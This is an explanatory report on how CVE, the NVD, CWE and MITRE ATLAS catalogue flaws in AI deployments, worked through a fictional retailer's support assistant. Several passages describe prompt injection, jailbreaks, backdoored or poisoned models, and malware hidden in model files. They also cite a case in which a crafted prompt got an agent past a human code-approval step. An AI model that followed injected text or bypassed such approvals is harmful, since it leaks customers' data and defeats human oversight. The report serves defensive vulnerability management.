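# Assessing vulnerabilities in an AI deployment with CVE, the National Vulnerability Database, CWE and MITRE ATLAS

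## What the four catalogues record and what an AI deployment consists of

Security teams learn about flaws in the software they run largely from public catalogues, and four of these matter to an organisation that wants to deploy an AI system. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products and gives each an identifier. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service, republishes that list with severity scores and product data added. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the mistakes that lead to such flaws. MITRE ATLAS, the newest of the four, describes how attackers attack AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains CVE, CWE and ATLAS.

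Most of an AI system is ordinary software with ordinary bugs, but its central component is a trained model, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from code that a programmer can correct. *Secure AI*, a project page from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, describes AI systems as open both to traditional vulnerabilities and to new attacks that exploit features specific to AI. CVE, the NVD and CWE developed around traditional vulnerabilities.

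### Vulnerability, weakness and attack technique

In December 2021, companies across the world searched for copies of Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write their logs. Most of its users didn't know that when logged text contained a certain pattern of characters, Log4j evaluated it as an expression, which could point to a program on a remote server. An attacker only had to type the pattern into a login box, or any other field that was logged, and the victim's machine could fetch and run the attacker's program.

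A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that someone can exploit to break its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The one in Log4j is CVE-2021-44228, nicknamed Log4Shell. The mistake behind it is a weakness, a general type of error that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. HackenProof, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, files it under CWE-917, in which a program fails to neutralise special characters before it evaluates an expression. The attacker's method, sending crafted text to an internet-facing program to run code on the machine behind it, is an attack technique. Upgrading Log4j removes the vulnerability from one machine, but the weakness can recur in future products and the technique still works against any other program with a suitable vulnerability.

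MITRE (2009) describes a weakness as a general type of developer error, regardless of context, that sometimes has no bearing on security. A weakness can become a vulnerability when it is in deployed software, in code that attackers may be able to reach, and the other conditions are right.

CVE records vulnerabilities in products, but an organisation also needs to know which of its own computers and services run those products. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, call a specific computer or service that runs a vulnerable product an instance. In their everyday example, a scanner identifies a web server as Apache version 2.2.31, and a simple lookup then shows that the server has CVE-2017-9788. The organisation itself has to find out that the server exists and which version it runs.

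Spring and colleagues also define vulnerability more broadly than above, to include configuration and design decisions. A Linux machine on which any user can overwrite the system's programs is vulnerable in that sense, even though the software itself is sound. Flaws of this sort, such as misconfigured file permissions, often never receive a CVE identifier. This gap is a problem for AI deployments, where much of the danger comes from how the components are connected.

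For Log4Shell, an analyst would open the CVE record to learn which product and versions are flawed. The NVD adds the severity, which is 10, the maximum on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It also adds machine-readable product names, so that a scanner can tell which installations the flaw affects. The CWE entry describes the kind of mistake the developers made, so the analyst knows what to look for in the company's own code. The analyst would look up the attacker's behaviour in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional networks, rather than in ATLAS, its counterpart for AI.

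Prompt injection shows why AI needed a counterpart. It is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a customer pastes a paragraph into a support chat, and the model acts on a command hidden in it. This closely resembles Log4Shell because in both cases a system treats a stranger's text as something to carry out. Unlike Log4j, however, a model that follows injected instructions often has neither faulty versions nor a corrected one, so CVE may have nothing to list, and the analyst has to look for the attack in ATLAS.

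### Who maintains the catalogues, who pays, and how data moves

According to the CVE Program's *History*, David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed CVE in a conference paper at Purdue University in January 1999. A working group formed around the idea, and the list, which began with 321 entries, opened to the public that September. MITRE shares the work of adding entries with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign identifiers and publish records within a stated scope. Many are software vendors covering their own products. Spring and colleagues counted about 120 CNAs in 2020. By 2025 there were more than 460, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025), which sponsors the programme.

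That sponsorship is a single point of failure. *CVE at a Crossroads*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the US government has been the programme's only funder since it began. The money nearly stopped in April 2025, when CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE reached its expiry date before the agency extended it by eleven months, as The Record reported in *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. In 2026 CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the looming deadline, and sources told Brumfield, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, that CVE now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. It is hard to judge from outside how secure this funding is, because even the programme's own board cannot see what the contract contains, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la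 Cisa*. In June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill. An interruption would have effects well beyond CVE, because the NVD and the European Union's vulnerability database both build on CVE identifiers.

The NVD is a separate programme that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched in 2005. The CVE Program's *CVE and NVD Relationship* describes the CVE list as feeding the NVD. After a CNA publishes a record, it typically appears in the NVD within an hour, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. NIST's analysts may then enrich the record with a severity score, product identifiers and a weakness type chosen from a shortened version of the CWE list. Since April 2026 they have routinely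 enriched only records that meet certain priority criteria, a change that NIST (2026) attributes to a surge in submissions.

CWE grew out of the same material. According to MITRE, its researchers grouped faults observed in real code into general classes in a project named PLOVER, work on definitions followed under a NIST project, and the first CWE list came out in 2006. MITRE says CISA sponsors CWE too. The version of 28 October 2026 holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). People outside MITRE help write the entries. For example, a working group that included university researchers and engineers from Intel, NXP and Siemens contributed a new entry in that version on chip designs that behave differently in simulation and after synthesis into hardware.

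Data also flows from CVE back to CWE. For its yearly ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, MITRE analysed 39,080 CVE records to find the mistake at the root of each and shared the data with CNAs for review, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). Cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a script planted by an attacker, came first, and SQL injection, in which a database runs commands hidden in a form field, came second, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. Both are old mistakes, and an AI application with a web front end can contain either.

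ATLAS is not part of this exchange between catalogues. According to Eidson, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, MITRE and Microsoft released it in autumn 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with eleven partners including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch, and it took its present name in spring 2021. Companies help pay for its growth. Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, invited them to contribute expertise and funding to a project for expanding ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thanked sixteen contributors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The same project made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies, and ATLAS moved to monthly releases.

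The two attack catalogues require different evidence. MITRE says it will not add a behaviour to ATT&CK if it is hypothetical or "only seen in a lab". MITRE (2023) explains that ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security researchers. An ATLAS technique may therefore be one that researchers have made work but no criminal has yet tried. This policy is probably right for a young field, but readers who assume that every entry records a real crime will overestimate how much crime there has been.

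MITRE distributes ATLAS as a separate data file containing tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, according to the project documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a software index. Analysts mostly have to link CVE records to ATLAS techniques themselves.

An empty search result means something different in each catalogue:

| Catalogue | Unit of record | Maintainer | Who may add entries | What a missing entry means |
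|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One vulnerability in a product | MITRE, with CISA funding | MITRE and the CNAs, each within its scope | Nobody has published a record. The flaw may still exist, unknown or unreported, or be of a kind that CVE rarely lists |
| NVD | One CVE record, with any enrichment | NIST | NIST, which takes in every published CVE record | No record: CVE has none either, or published it within the last hour or so. No score or product data: nobody has supplied it, however severe the flaw |
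| CWE | One type of weakness | MITRE, with CISA funding | MITRE, with proposals and drafts from the community | Nobody has described this type of mistake separately; a broader entry may cover it |
| ATLAS | One attacker technique, with related mitigations and case studies | MITRE, with industry partners | MITRE, with proposals from the community | MITRE has not documented the attack. It may still work |

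### The parts of an AI deployment

The example deployment is a customer-support assistant built by a fictional retailer. A customer asks where a parcel is and whether it can be returned. The retailer's application, which its developers wrote with the LangChain framework, searches a vector database for relevant passages from the returns policy and puts them into a prompt with the question. A serving engine passes the prompt to a language model that the retailer downloaded from a public hub and runs on its own machines with PyTorch. The model outputs a request for the order's status, which the application forwards to a tool server. The model then uses the result to write a reply. When the retailer's machines are overloaded or down, the application sends the prompt to another company's hosted model instead.

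The model weights are the numbers that training produced, stored in one or more files. "Open-weight" means that anyone may download them, and hubs such as Hugging Face offer many open-weight models from publishers of varying reliability. A model file can contain a program, even though weights look like inert data. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024) describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid malware in ResNet18, an open image-recognition model, and it ran ransomware automatically. The retailer therefore needs to know which file it has, who supplied it, and what format it is in, just as it would for a program.

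The loading and serving software consists of PyTorch, a library that reads the weights and does the arithmetic, and a serving engine, such as vLLM, which accepts requests over the network and schedules them on the hardware. The older catalogues are well suited to this software. Spring and colleagues found that the existing system handled programming mistakes in machine-learning libraries without difficulty, and cited a CVE record for TensorFlow, a library comparable to PyTorch. In 2020, they still treated the question of whether a flaw in a model itself should receive an identifier as a thought experiment.

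LangChain is the application framework, the code that assembles prompts and decides what to do with the model's output. It has version numbers and CVE records like any other package. The retailer's own code on top of it has no CVE records unless somebody publishes one, so CWE is the more useful catalogue for that code.

The retrieval store is the vector database, which keeps documents as lists of numbers so that software can find passages close in meaning to a question. The database program can have vulnerabilities, and its contents are a separate concern because anyone who can change a stored document can add text to the model's input without using the chat window.

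Tools are functions that the model can call. In the example deployment, a single tool server provides functions for looking up orders and opening refund requests. The server's permissions limit the harm an attacker can do. An attacker who takes control of a model without tools may get it to produce embarrassing text or reveal private information in its prompt, while one who takes control of this assistant may get refunds.

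The hosted model is software that the retailer uses but has no copy of. The retailer cannot see the weights or the versions of the serving software behind the supplier's interface, and it cannot scan or patch anything there. It can only ask the supplier, read the contract, and test the service from outside as far as the service's terms allow.

### Due diligence as a repeatable check

Due diligence on such a deployment means a check with a written record detailed enough for a second person to repeat it. The check starts with an inventory, such as a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a system's components and versions. An AI version also lists models and datasets. The retailer searches CVE and the NVD for each component, reviews its own code and configuration using CWE as a guide, and goes through ATLAS for attacks that fit the way the components connect.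 For every finding, it records the evidence, the decision and the reason, even if it decides to do nothing.

The record needs dates, and version numbers for the catalogues that have them, because the catalogues change. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 new CVEs had appeared in 2026 by mid-September, or about 260 a day. A search that found nothing is weak evidence within a month, even if the retailer has changed nothing, so the retailer has to repeat the check on a schedule as well as before launch and after each upgrade. When another vulnerability like Log4Shell appears, a company with a current inventory can also look up within minutes whether it runs the affected library, instead of having to search its machines.

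## Which AI flaws receive a CVE identifier

The CVE list contains only the flaws that somebody chose to list, and for most products the maker gets to decide first. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) govern that decision. They contain almost nothing specific to AI, apart from a provision that a CNA must not assign or refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology. A flaw in a language model therefore has to pass the same test as a flaw in any other software. But many provisions use "should" rather than "must", so two CNAs can treat similar flaws differently without breaking a rule.

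### From a report to a published record

Suppose a researcher discovers that vLLM, the retailer's serving engine, runs code hidden in a specially written request. The researcher first has to find the responsible CNA in the CVE Program's list of partners, which gives each CNA's scope. The CNA whose scope fits best gets the first chance to assign an identifier. That CNA is often the product's supplier, but open-source foundations, national response teams and security researchers can be CNAs too. HiddenLayer, whose researchers hid malware in an image-recognition model, is one example.

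If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses to assign an identifier, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the case passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root decides whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The other CNA may be a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, which takes cases no other CNA covers. A researcher who has kept the flaw secret can respond to a refusal only through the programme's dispute procedure.

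The CNA that handles the report has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The programme's definition covers exploitable flaws in products and conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. The CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its scope, and the flaw is public or probably will be. The flaw doesn't need to have a fix. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can refer to the issue.

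The product also needs to have been publicly available at some point. This rules out the application that the retailer's own developers wrote. A search of CVE would find no entry for that code, even if it contained a well-known type of vulnerability.

The CNA can reserve an identifier, with the details kept private, while the supplier works on a fix. For example, a CNA reserved CVE-2026-96893 on 23 September 2026 and published the record on 13 October, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page of a European vulnerability database.

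The CVE Program has no disclosure policy of its own, so the people involved decide how long the details stay private. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before the company publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw from 90 days to 30, and the wait for other flaws to 45 days. The new deadlines apply to reports that Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027. Anthropic made the change because when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). With the shorter deadlines, the retailer may read about a serious flaw before the supplier has a fix.

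After disclosing a flaw, a CNA should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, identify the type of vulnerability, describe the flaw, and link to at least one public source. It must not be the first public disclosure of the flaw. The supplier's advisory can appear up to three days before the CVE record, so the retailer has good reason to subscribe to advisories for its most exposed components.

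A CNA may later reject a published record if it is found not to describe a vulnerability or to duplicate another record, but must explain why. A disputed record stays public, with a tag and an explanation of the disagreement. The programme updated its dispute policy in 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025), but at a CVE Board (2025) meeting that October, members still disagreed about how to handle records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final ruling. Others preferred to leave both positions on the record and let users decide according to their circumstances. Without a final ruling, the retailer has to decide which position fits its setup.

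### How the test applies to five AI flaws

Deserialization turns a stored file back into objects that a program can use. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run during loading. Suppose a library's developers promise that it loads weights without running any instructions, but a specially made file gets past its checks. This is a vulnerability in the library, because anyone who opens the file may lose control of the machine and the developers can fix the code. The malicious file itself gets no identifier, because CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

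Products that contain the same faulty code share a CVE identifier. But if several products each use pickle carelessly in their own code, each gets a separate identifier, because a safe way to load weights exists and none of them uses it. A fix for PyTorch therefore doesn't mean that a similar problem in vLLM is fixed, so the retailer has to search for each component separately.

A prompt injection flaw that leaks data can also receive a CVE identifier. CVE-2024-3303 concerns GitLab, a platform on which companies store and discuss their code. According to GCVE's *CWE-1427*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only certain users may read. The record lists affected versions from 16.0 onwards and corrected versions for three release lines. A record from August 2026 describes a flaw with worse effects in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools,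 which gives AI agents functions to call. GCVE reports that a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a human approves code and run any Python program on the agent's machine. Version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw.

In both cases a model followed an attacker's text, but the suppliers could correct the software that gave the model access to data or tools. The retailer's assistant would have the same kind of flaw if a customer's message made the model look up another customer's order and the tool server returned it. That flaw would meet the definition of a vulnerability, but it would not get a CVE identifier if the faulty check were in code that only the retailer runs.

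A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. If a customer persuades the assistant to write an obscene poem, nobody gains access to anything, and CNAs should not treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. They should also generally reject ways of evading detection, unless a product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A safety filter could therefore receive an identifier if it fails to block a particular attack that its supplier promised it would block, but the model behind it would not.

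A poisoned model has had its training data or weights tampered with so that it misbehaves, often only when a hidden trigger appears in its input. Under the rules, CNAs may treat a product modified to be malicious, for example with a backdoor, as a vulnerability. If an attacker replaced the files of a popular model on a public hub, a CNA could assign an identifier to the altered version, but the rules don't require it to. A model built to be malicious from the start is closer to malware, which is ineligible. The publisher of a model on a hub may well not be a CNA, so the report could end up with a CNA of last resort.

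Whether a misconfiguration receives a CVE identifier depends on who chose the setting. A vector database that comes with no password has an insecure default, which a CNA should accept as a vulnerability. If the database came with a password and the retailer's administrator switched it off, the mistake is the retailer's, and no record will exist. People can disagree about which case applies, as with the disputed record for Ray, a framework that spreads AI workloads across many machines.

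### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

These answers require some interpretation. At a December meeting of the CVE Board (2024), one member said it was urgent to define limits for AI vulnerabilities, because outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVE inconsistently. An AI working group of about 30 people had just written a survey on which AI flaws should qualify.

In January the CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results" from the answers, and the group turned to more basic work, such as distinguishing a model from a system, an architecture and a set of parameters. Earlier that month, members of the CVE Board (2025) had agreed to explain the group's findings in a blog post before issuing formal guidance, so that the guidance would not surprise anyone. The CVE Program (2025) reports that the post was published on 18 February 2025 and that the group asked CNAs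 and other AI groups for comments.

Keller's blog post for the security company Zafran, *No CVE, no problem*, describes the group's early conclusions on prompt injection. An injected prompt that only gets past a filter is a detection bypass and generally shouldn't receive an identifier, but one that exposes personal data or reaches hidden functions can. This distinction closely follows the existing rules and fits the GitLab record, which users could act on by upgrading GitLab.

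According to the CVE Board's records, by October 2025 the working group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering deserialization bugs and prompt injection. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members were still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and they wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities clearly from weaknesses and exploits. More than a year after the group formed, CNAs were still relying mostly on the general rules and their own judgement.

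### OpenAI's policy and the customers of hosted models

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and published its assignment policy on 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns identifiers to exploitable and important vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour are outside the policy, and researchers have to report them through separate channels. Misconfigurations and changes that only add an extra layer of defence never receive an identifier. The policy covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so it does not commit the company to publishing what its own staff find.

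Keller says that flaws like the seven in ChatGPT that attackers might use to leak personal data typically receive no identifier, because they concern the behaviour of a system rather than a discrete defect that someone can patch. But the working group's distinction seems to make leaks of personal data eligible. OpenAI's policy suggests a simpler reason, which is that flaws OpenAI can fix on its own servers generally get no identifier, whether or not they involve a model.

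If the retailer's backup model came from OpenAI, a flaw in a client library the retailer installs could appear in CVE, and a scanner could find it. A flaw on OpenAI's servers that let one customer read another's prompts probably would not appear, however serious it was.

This policy is reasonable in that an identifier mainly helps people to find and update vulnerable software, and customers can't update OpenAI's servers. But the retailer might still need to act after a flaw in those servers, for example by replacing access keys, checking its logs or telling its own customers that their messages leaked. Under the CNA rules, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to take action or assess their risk. The CVE record format also has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Other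 large suppliers use CVE more widely for such services. According to the CVE Board, Microsoft introduced records in June 2024 for cloud vulnerabilities that require no action from users, and Google later did the same.

OpenAI's refusal may not be final, either. When a CNA has announced in advance that it won't assign an identifier and the flaw is already public, the decision passes to a Root. A researcher could publish a server-side flaw and ask the Root to have another CNA record it. This requires someone outside OpenAI who knows about the flaw and is willing to pursue it.

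The retailer should therefore not treat an empty CVE search as evidence that a hosted model is secure. It needs to get information about flaws from the supplier, preferably under a contract that requires prompt notice of security incidents, including the dates and the data involved. Before signing, it can also ask whether the supplier publishes records for server-side flaws. A supplier with many records may simply be more open than one with none.

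### Whether models should have identifiers of their own

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues in detail that models should be kept out of the CVE list. NVIDIA argues that a model is a file of numbers, which a framework loads and an application exposes to users. For any proposed record, it asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

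NVIDIA then applies this reasoning to the main kinds of attack. With enough queries, an attacker can imitate a model or recover some of its weights, but this works against any model with unrestricted access, and the operator can limit queries or make the outputs less detailed. An attacker may also be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, or get the model to repeat it. Small changes to an image can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and a jailbreak can make a language model ignore its restrictions. In each case, NVIDIA says, the model is applying its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to control access or detect hostile input. But when code in a model file runs during loading, the fault is in the file format or the framework.

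NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the vulnerability is in the application that passed on the attacker's text.

NVIDIA makes one exception, when someone deliberately poisons the training data to implant a backdoor. The result is a specific file with a reproducible fault, so an identifier may help people track it. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where the data came from and whether the file is authentic.

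In a 2020 thought experiment, Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, considered the opposite policy, under which flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models would receive CVE identifiers. They saw better communication as one benefit, because academic researchers knew a great deal about attacks on models but had no clear way to reach the people who ran those models in working systems. An identifier could help even without a patch, because an operator who learns of a problem can remove the model's access to tools or switch to another model.

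CISA has urged AI engineers to track model vulnerabilities with something like CVE, according to StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*. StackAware calls this a bad recommendation because CVE already produces a lot of noise and AI systems don't always behave the same way twice. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, by contrast, supports building new AI vulnerability standards into established frameworks such as CVE.

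Another argument for including AI flaws in CVE is based on the result of an attack. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes the view that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. NVIDIA could accept this and still say that the record should name the application, in which case the disagreement is about which product is at fault.

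The CNA rules have a provision for products that become vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, though it may not have been written with language models in mind. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that fails to do so gets its own identifier. If there is none, all the products share a single identifier. For applications built on a language model, the number of identifiers therefore depends on whether an application can use the model securely.

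The retailer can prevent many data leaks even though it may be unable to stop its model from acting on a malicious message. Its tool server can check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer before returning it, so the model never receives another customer's order. This supports NVIDIA's position. With a backdoored model, the retailer can't design reliable checks because it doesn't know the trigger or what the model will do when it appears. NVIDIA's exception, which gives the model itself an identifier in that case, seems right.

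NVIDIA's more general claims are weaker. It says that CVE exists to track fixable flaws, but CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available. It also treats most attacks as problems common to all models, although a developer can retrain a model to resist a particular attack. For example, one remedy NVIDIA proposes for leaks of training data is differential privacy, which usually means adding noise during training. This produces a new model rather than changing the application, and customers could learn from an identifier for the old version that they should upgrade.

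Resistance to an attack is a matter of degree. If a jailbreak works in 40% of attempts on one version of a model and 5% on the next, it isn't clear whether the new version is affected. A CVE record has to state which versions are affected, because scanners match on versions. Until there is an agreed threshold, records for ordinary model behaviour would probably be hard to use, so NVIDIA is right about most cases for now. Operators still need another way to learn about these attacks.

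### How many AI flaws reach the list, and which reports vendors accept

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) measured how much of the CVE list concerns AI. The study classified about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI. The supply-chain category consists of traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI systems depend on, while the adversarial category covers attacks on AI itself. AI agents did the sorting, with one agent proposing an answer and another criticising it. The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

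About 1.57% of the records concerned AI. Supply-chain vulnerabilities made up 1.05% of the total (roughly 1,340 records) and adversarial ones 0.52% (roughly 670). Disclosures with adversarial implications have increased since 2024, but some categories in NIST's taxonomy remain poorly represented.

The adversarial figure is the less certain of the two because the category is so small. If the system had wrongly put just one in 200 of the non-AI records into it, those errors would account for about 630 records. Maugeri recommends that future work use full advisories and related CWE entries, since a CVE record is often too brief to show how an attack works. The study can't show how common adversarial flaws are in practice, because CNAs filter out many of them before they reach the list. Still, it found that most AI-related records describe ordinary bugs in the software around the model, as the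 rules would lead one to expect.

Piao and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when a researcher tries to report a flaw to a vendor. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products by the research firm Gartner and searched for their disclosure policies on company websites, bug-bounty platforms and elsewhere. They found policies for 168 companies, while the other 96 (36%) had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and coded them by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement.

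The policies contained 140 mentions of specific AI vulnerabilities, and vendors were much readier to accept some types than others:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
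| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

In explaining their exclusions, eight vendors said they wanted more evidence of harm, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said researchers could not reliably reproduce the problem. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. These reasons resemble the tests in the CNA rules, though most of the vendors were writing about bug reports and rewards rather than CVE.

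The numbers are small and come from the minority of vendors that mention AI. They also don't show which flaws end up in CVE, because a vendor can accept a report of prompt injection, pay the researcher and fix the flaw on its servers without publishing a CVE record. But the policies show where reports are likely to stall. Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving AI vendors. Most concerned harmful content, which vendors often exclude, rather than technical attacks.

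A supplier's disclosure policy is easy for the retailer to check and worth recording. A researcher who has no way to report a flaw to the supplier may publish it without warning or never disclose it. In the study, 68% of data-science and machine-learning platform vendors had no reporting channel, compared with 8% of model providers.

### AI developers as CNAs

AI companies have also become important to CVE because they find flaws in other people's software. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on coordinating vulnerabilities, said that AI companies should be better represented in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The programme had 502 CNAs by then.

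The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI developers assign identifiers to the flaws their systems find. It doesn't change the definition of a vulnerability, so it doesn't make jailbreaks newly eligible for identifiers. Participants must supply reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding. They must not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, they must tell the supplier that it may choose a CNA, and they can publish a record themselves if none appears within 72 hours.

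Other conditions are meant to make the records more useful. Participants should propose a fix where feasible, unless the supplier doesn't want one, and give precise ranges of affected versions. They must also consider whether anyone is likely to run the product in a way that exposes the flaw. If attackers could reach it only in an unsupported setup with no real security relevance, the AI developer should not assign an identifier. This should spare companies such as the retailer some alerts about flaws that don't matter to them, but the AI developer must guess how others use the software.

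The pilot runs for six months, after which the CVE Program will review the results and decide whether to continue, change or end it. Its terms list no participants, and there are no results from it in the notes of a forum on AI-enabled discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July. The notes do show why the programme wants help. Some forum participants described ten times as many reports as before, including many duplicates and false alarms. Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort were struggling with incomplete findings and with flaws in abandoned projects with no obvious owner. As their queues grow, the 72-hour limits become harder to meet.

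Many confirmed flaws have no CVE record. Project Glasswing lets organisations that secure critical software use Anthropic's most capable models for cybersecurity. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Even if all of the roughly 67,000 CVE records from 2026 up to mid-September described Glasswing findings, about 62,000 findings would have no record of their own. Some of these are probably duplicates, or flaws in private software that CVE doesn't cover. Many of the rest may be in products that companies use every day, and a CVE search cannot yet find them.

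## Finding the records that apply through the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE record helps the retailer only if the retailer can match it to something it runs. This is hard because hundreds of CNAs each describe products in their own words. NIST's analysts add standard product names to solve this problem. According to *Never Emitted* (2026), a study of GitHub's vulnerability records, most scanners read the NVD's copy of CVE data rather than the original.

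According to NIST, an analyst enriching a record first reads and labels the linked sources. The analyst then searches the web for more public information, assigns a weakness type, and adds a severity score if nobody has supplied one. Finally, the analyst adds an applicability statement, a machine-readable list of the affected products. It uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme whose dictionary NIST maintains. The statement can include conditions, such as that an application is vulnerable only when it runs on a certain operating system. A second analyst checks the result before publication.

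Analysts spend most of their time on the applicability statement, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). They write it by hand, which takes longer if the product isn't in the dictionary yet. Some suppliers submit their own statements, but even large companies have struggled with NIST's format, so analysts have to redo them.

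### From an inventory to a finding

CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in PyTorch. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious model file could run code even when a developer used the loading option meant to prevent this. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. Suppose the retailer has version 2.5.1.

The retailer starts with its SBOM. A tool should generate it from the installed system, because a developer's own list may give only a version range, such as "PyTorch 2.0 or later". The SBOM also needs to include packages that other packages installed. The retailer's serving engine, vLLM, installs PyTorch automatically, so a list of the packages the developers chose might leave PyTorch out.

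Next, the retailer converts each entry to a name that a database can search for. The CPE name for this version of PyTorch is:

`cpe:2.3:a:linuxfoundation:pytorch:2.5.1:*:*:*:*:python:*:*`

The "2.3" is the version of the naming scheme and "a" stands for application. The vendor, product and version follow. An asterisk means any value, and "python" is the environment the software runs in. The other common scheme is the package URL (PURL), which is shorter:

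`pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`

This gives the package index (PyPI, the main public source of Python packages), the package's name there, and the version.

The two schemes use different names for the library. It is "torch" in Python's installer, and "pytorch" from the vendor "linuxfoundation" in the CPE dictionary. A scanner needs a table that connects the two, and if it guesses the vendor wrongly it may find nothing. A tool can build the PURL directly from the installer's records, so there is less to guess. The CVE Program reports that at its July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect flaws to products, and recommended putting PURLs in SBOMs. But PURLs are designed for packages, so the retailer still needs CPE for a commercial firewall or a graphics card.

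The retailer then searches the NVD, either on its website or through its programming interface, which accepts a CPE name and returns the records whose applicability statements match. It should also search for the word "PyTorch", which produces more irrelevant results but can find records that have no applicability statement.

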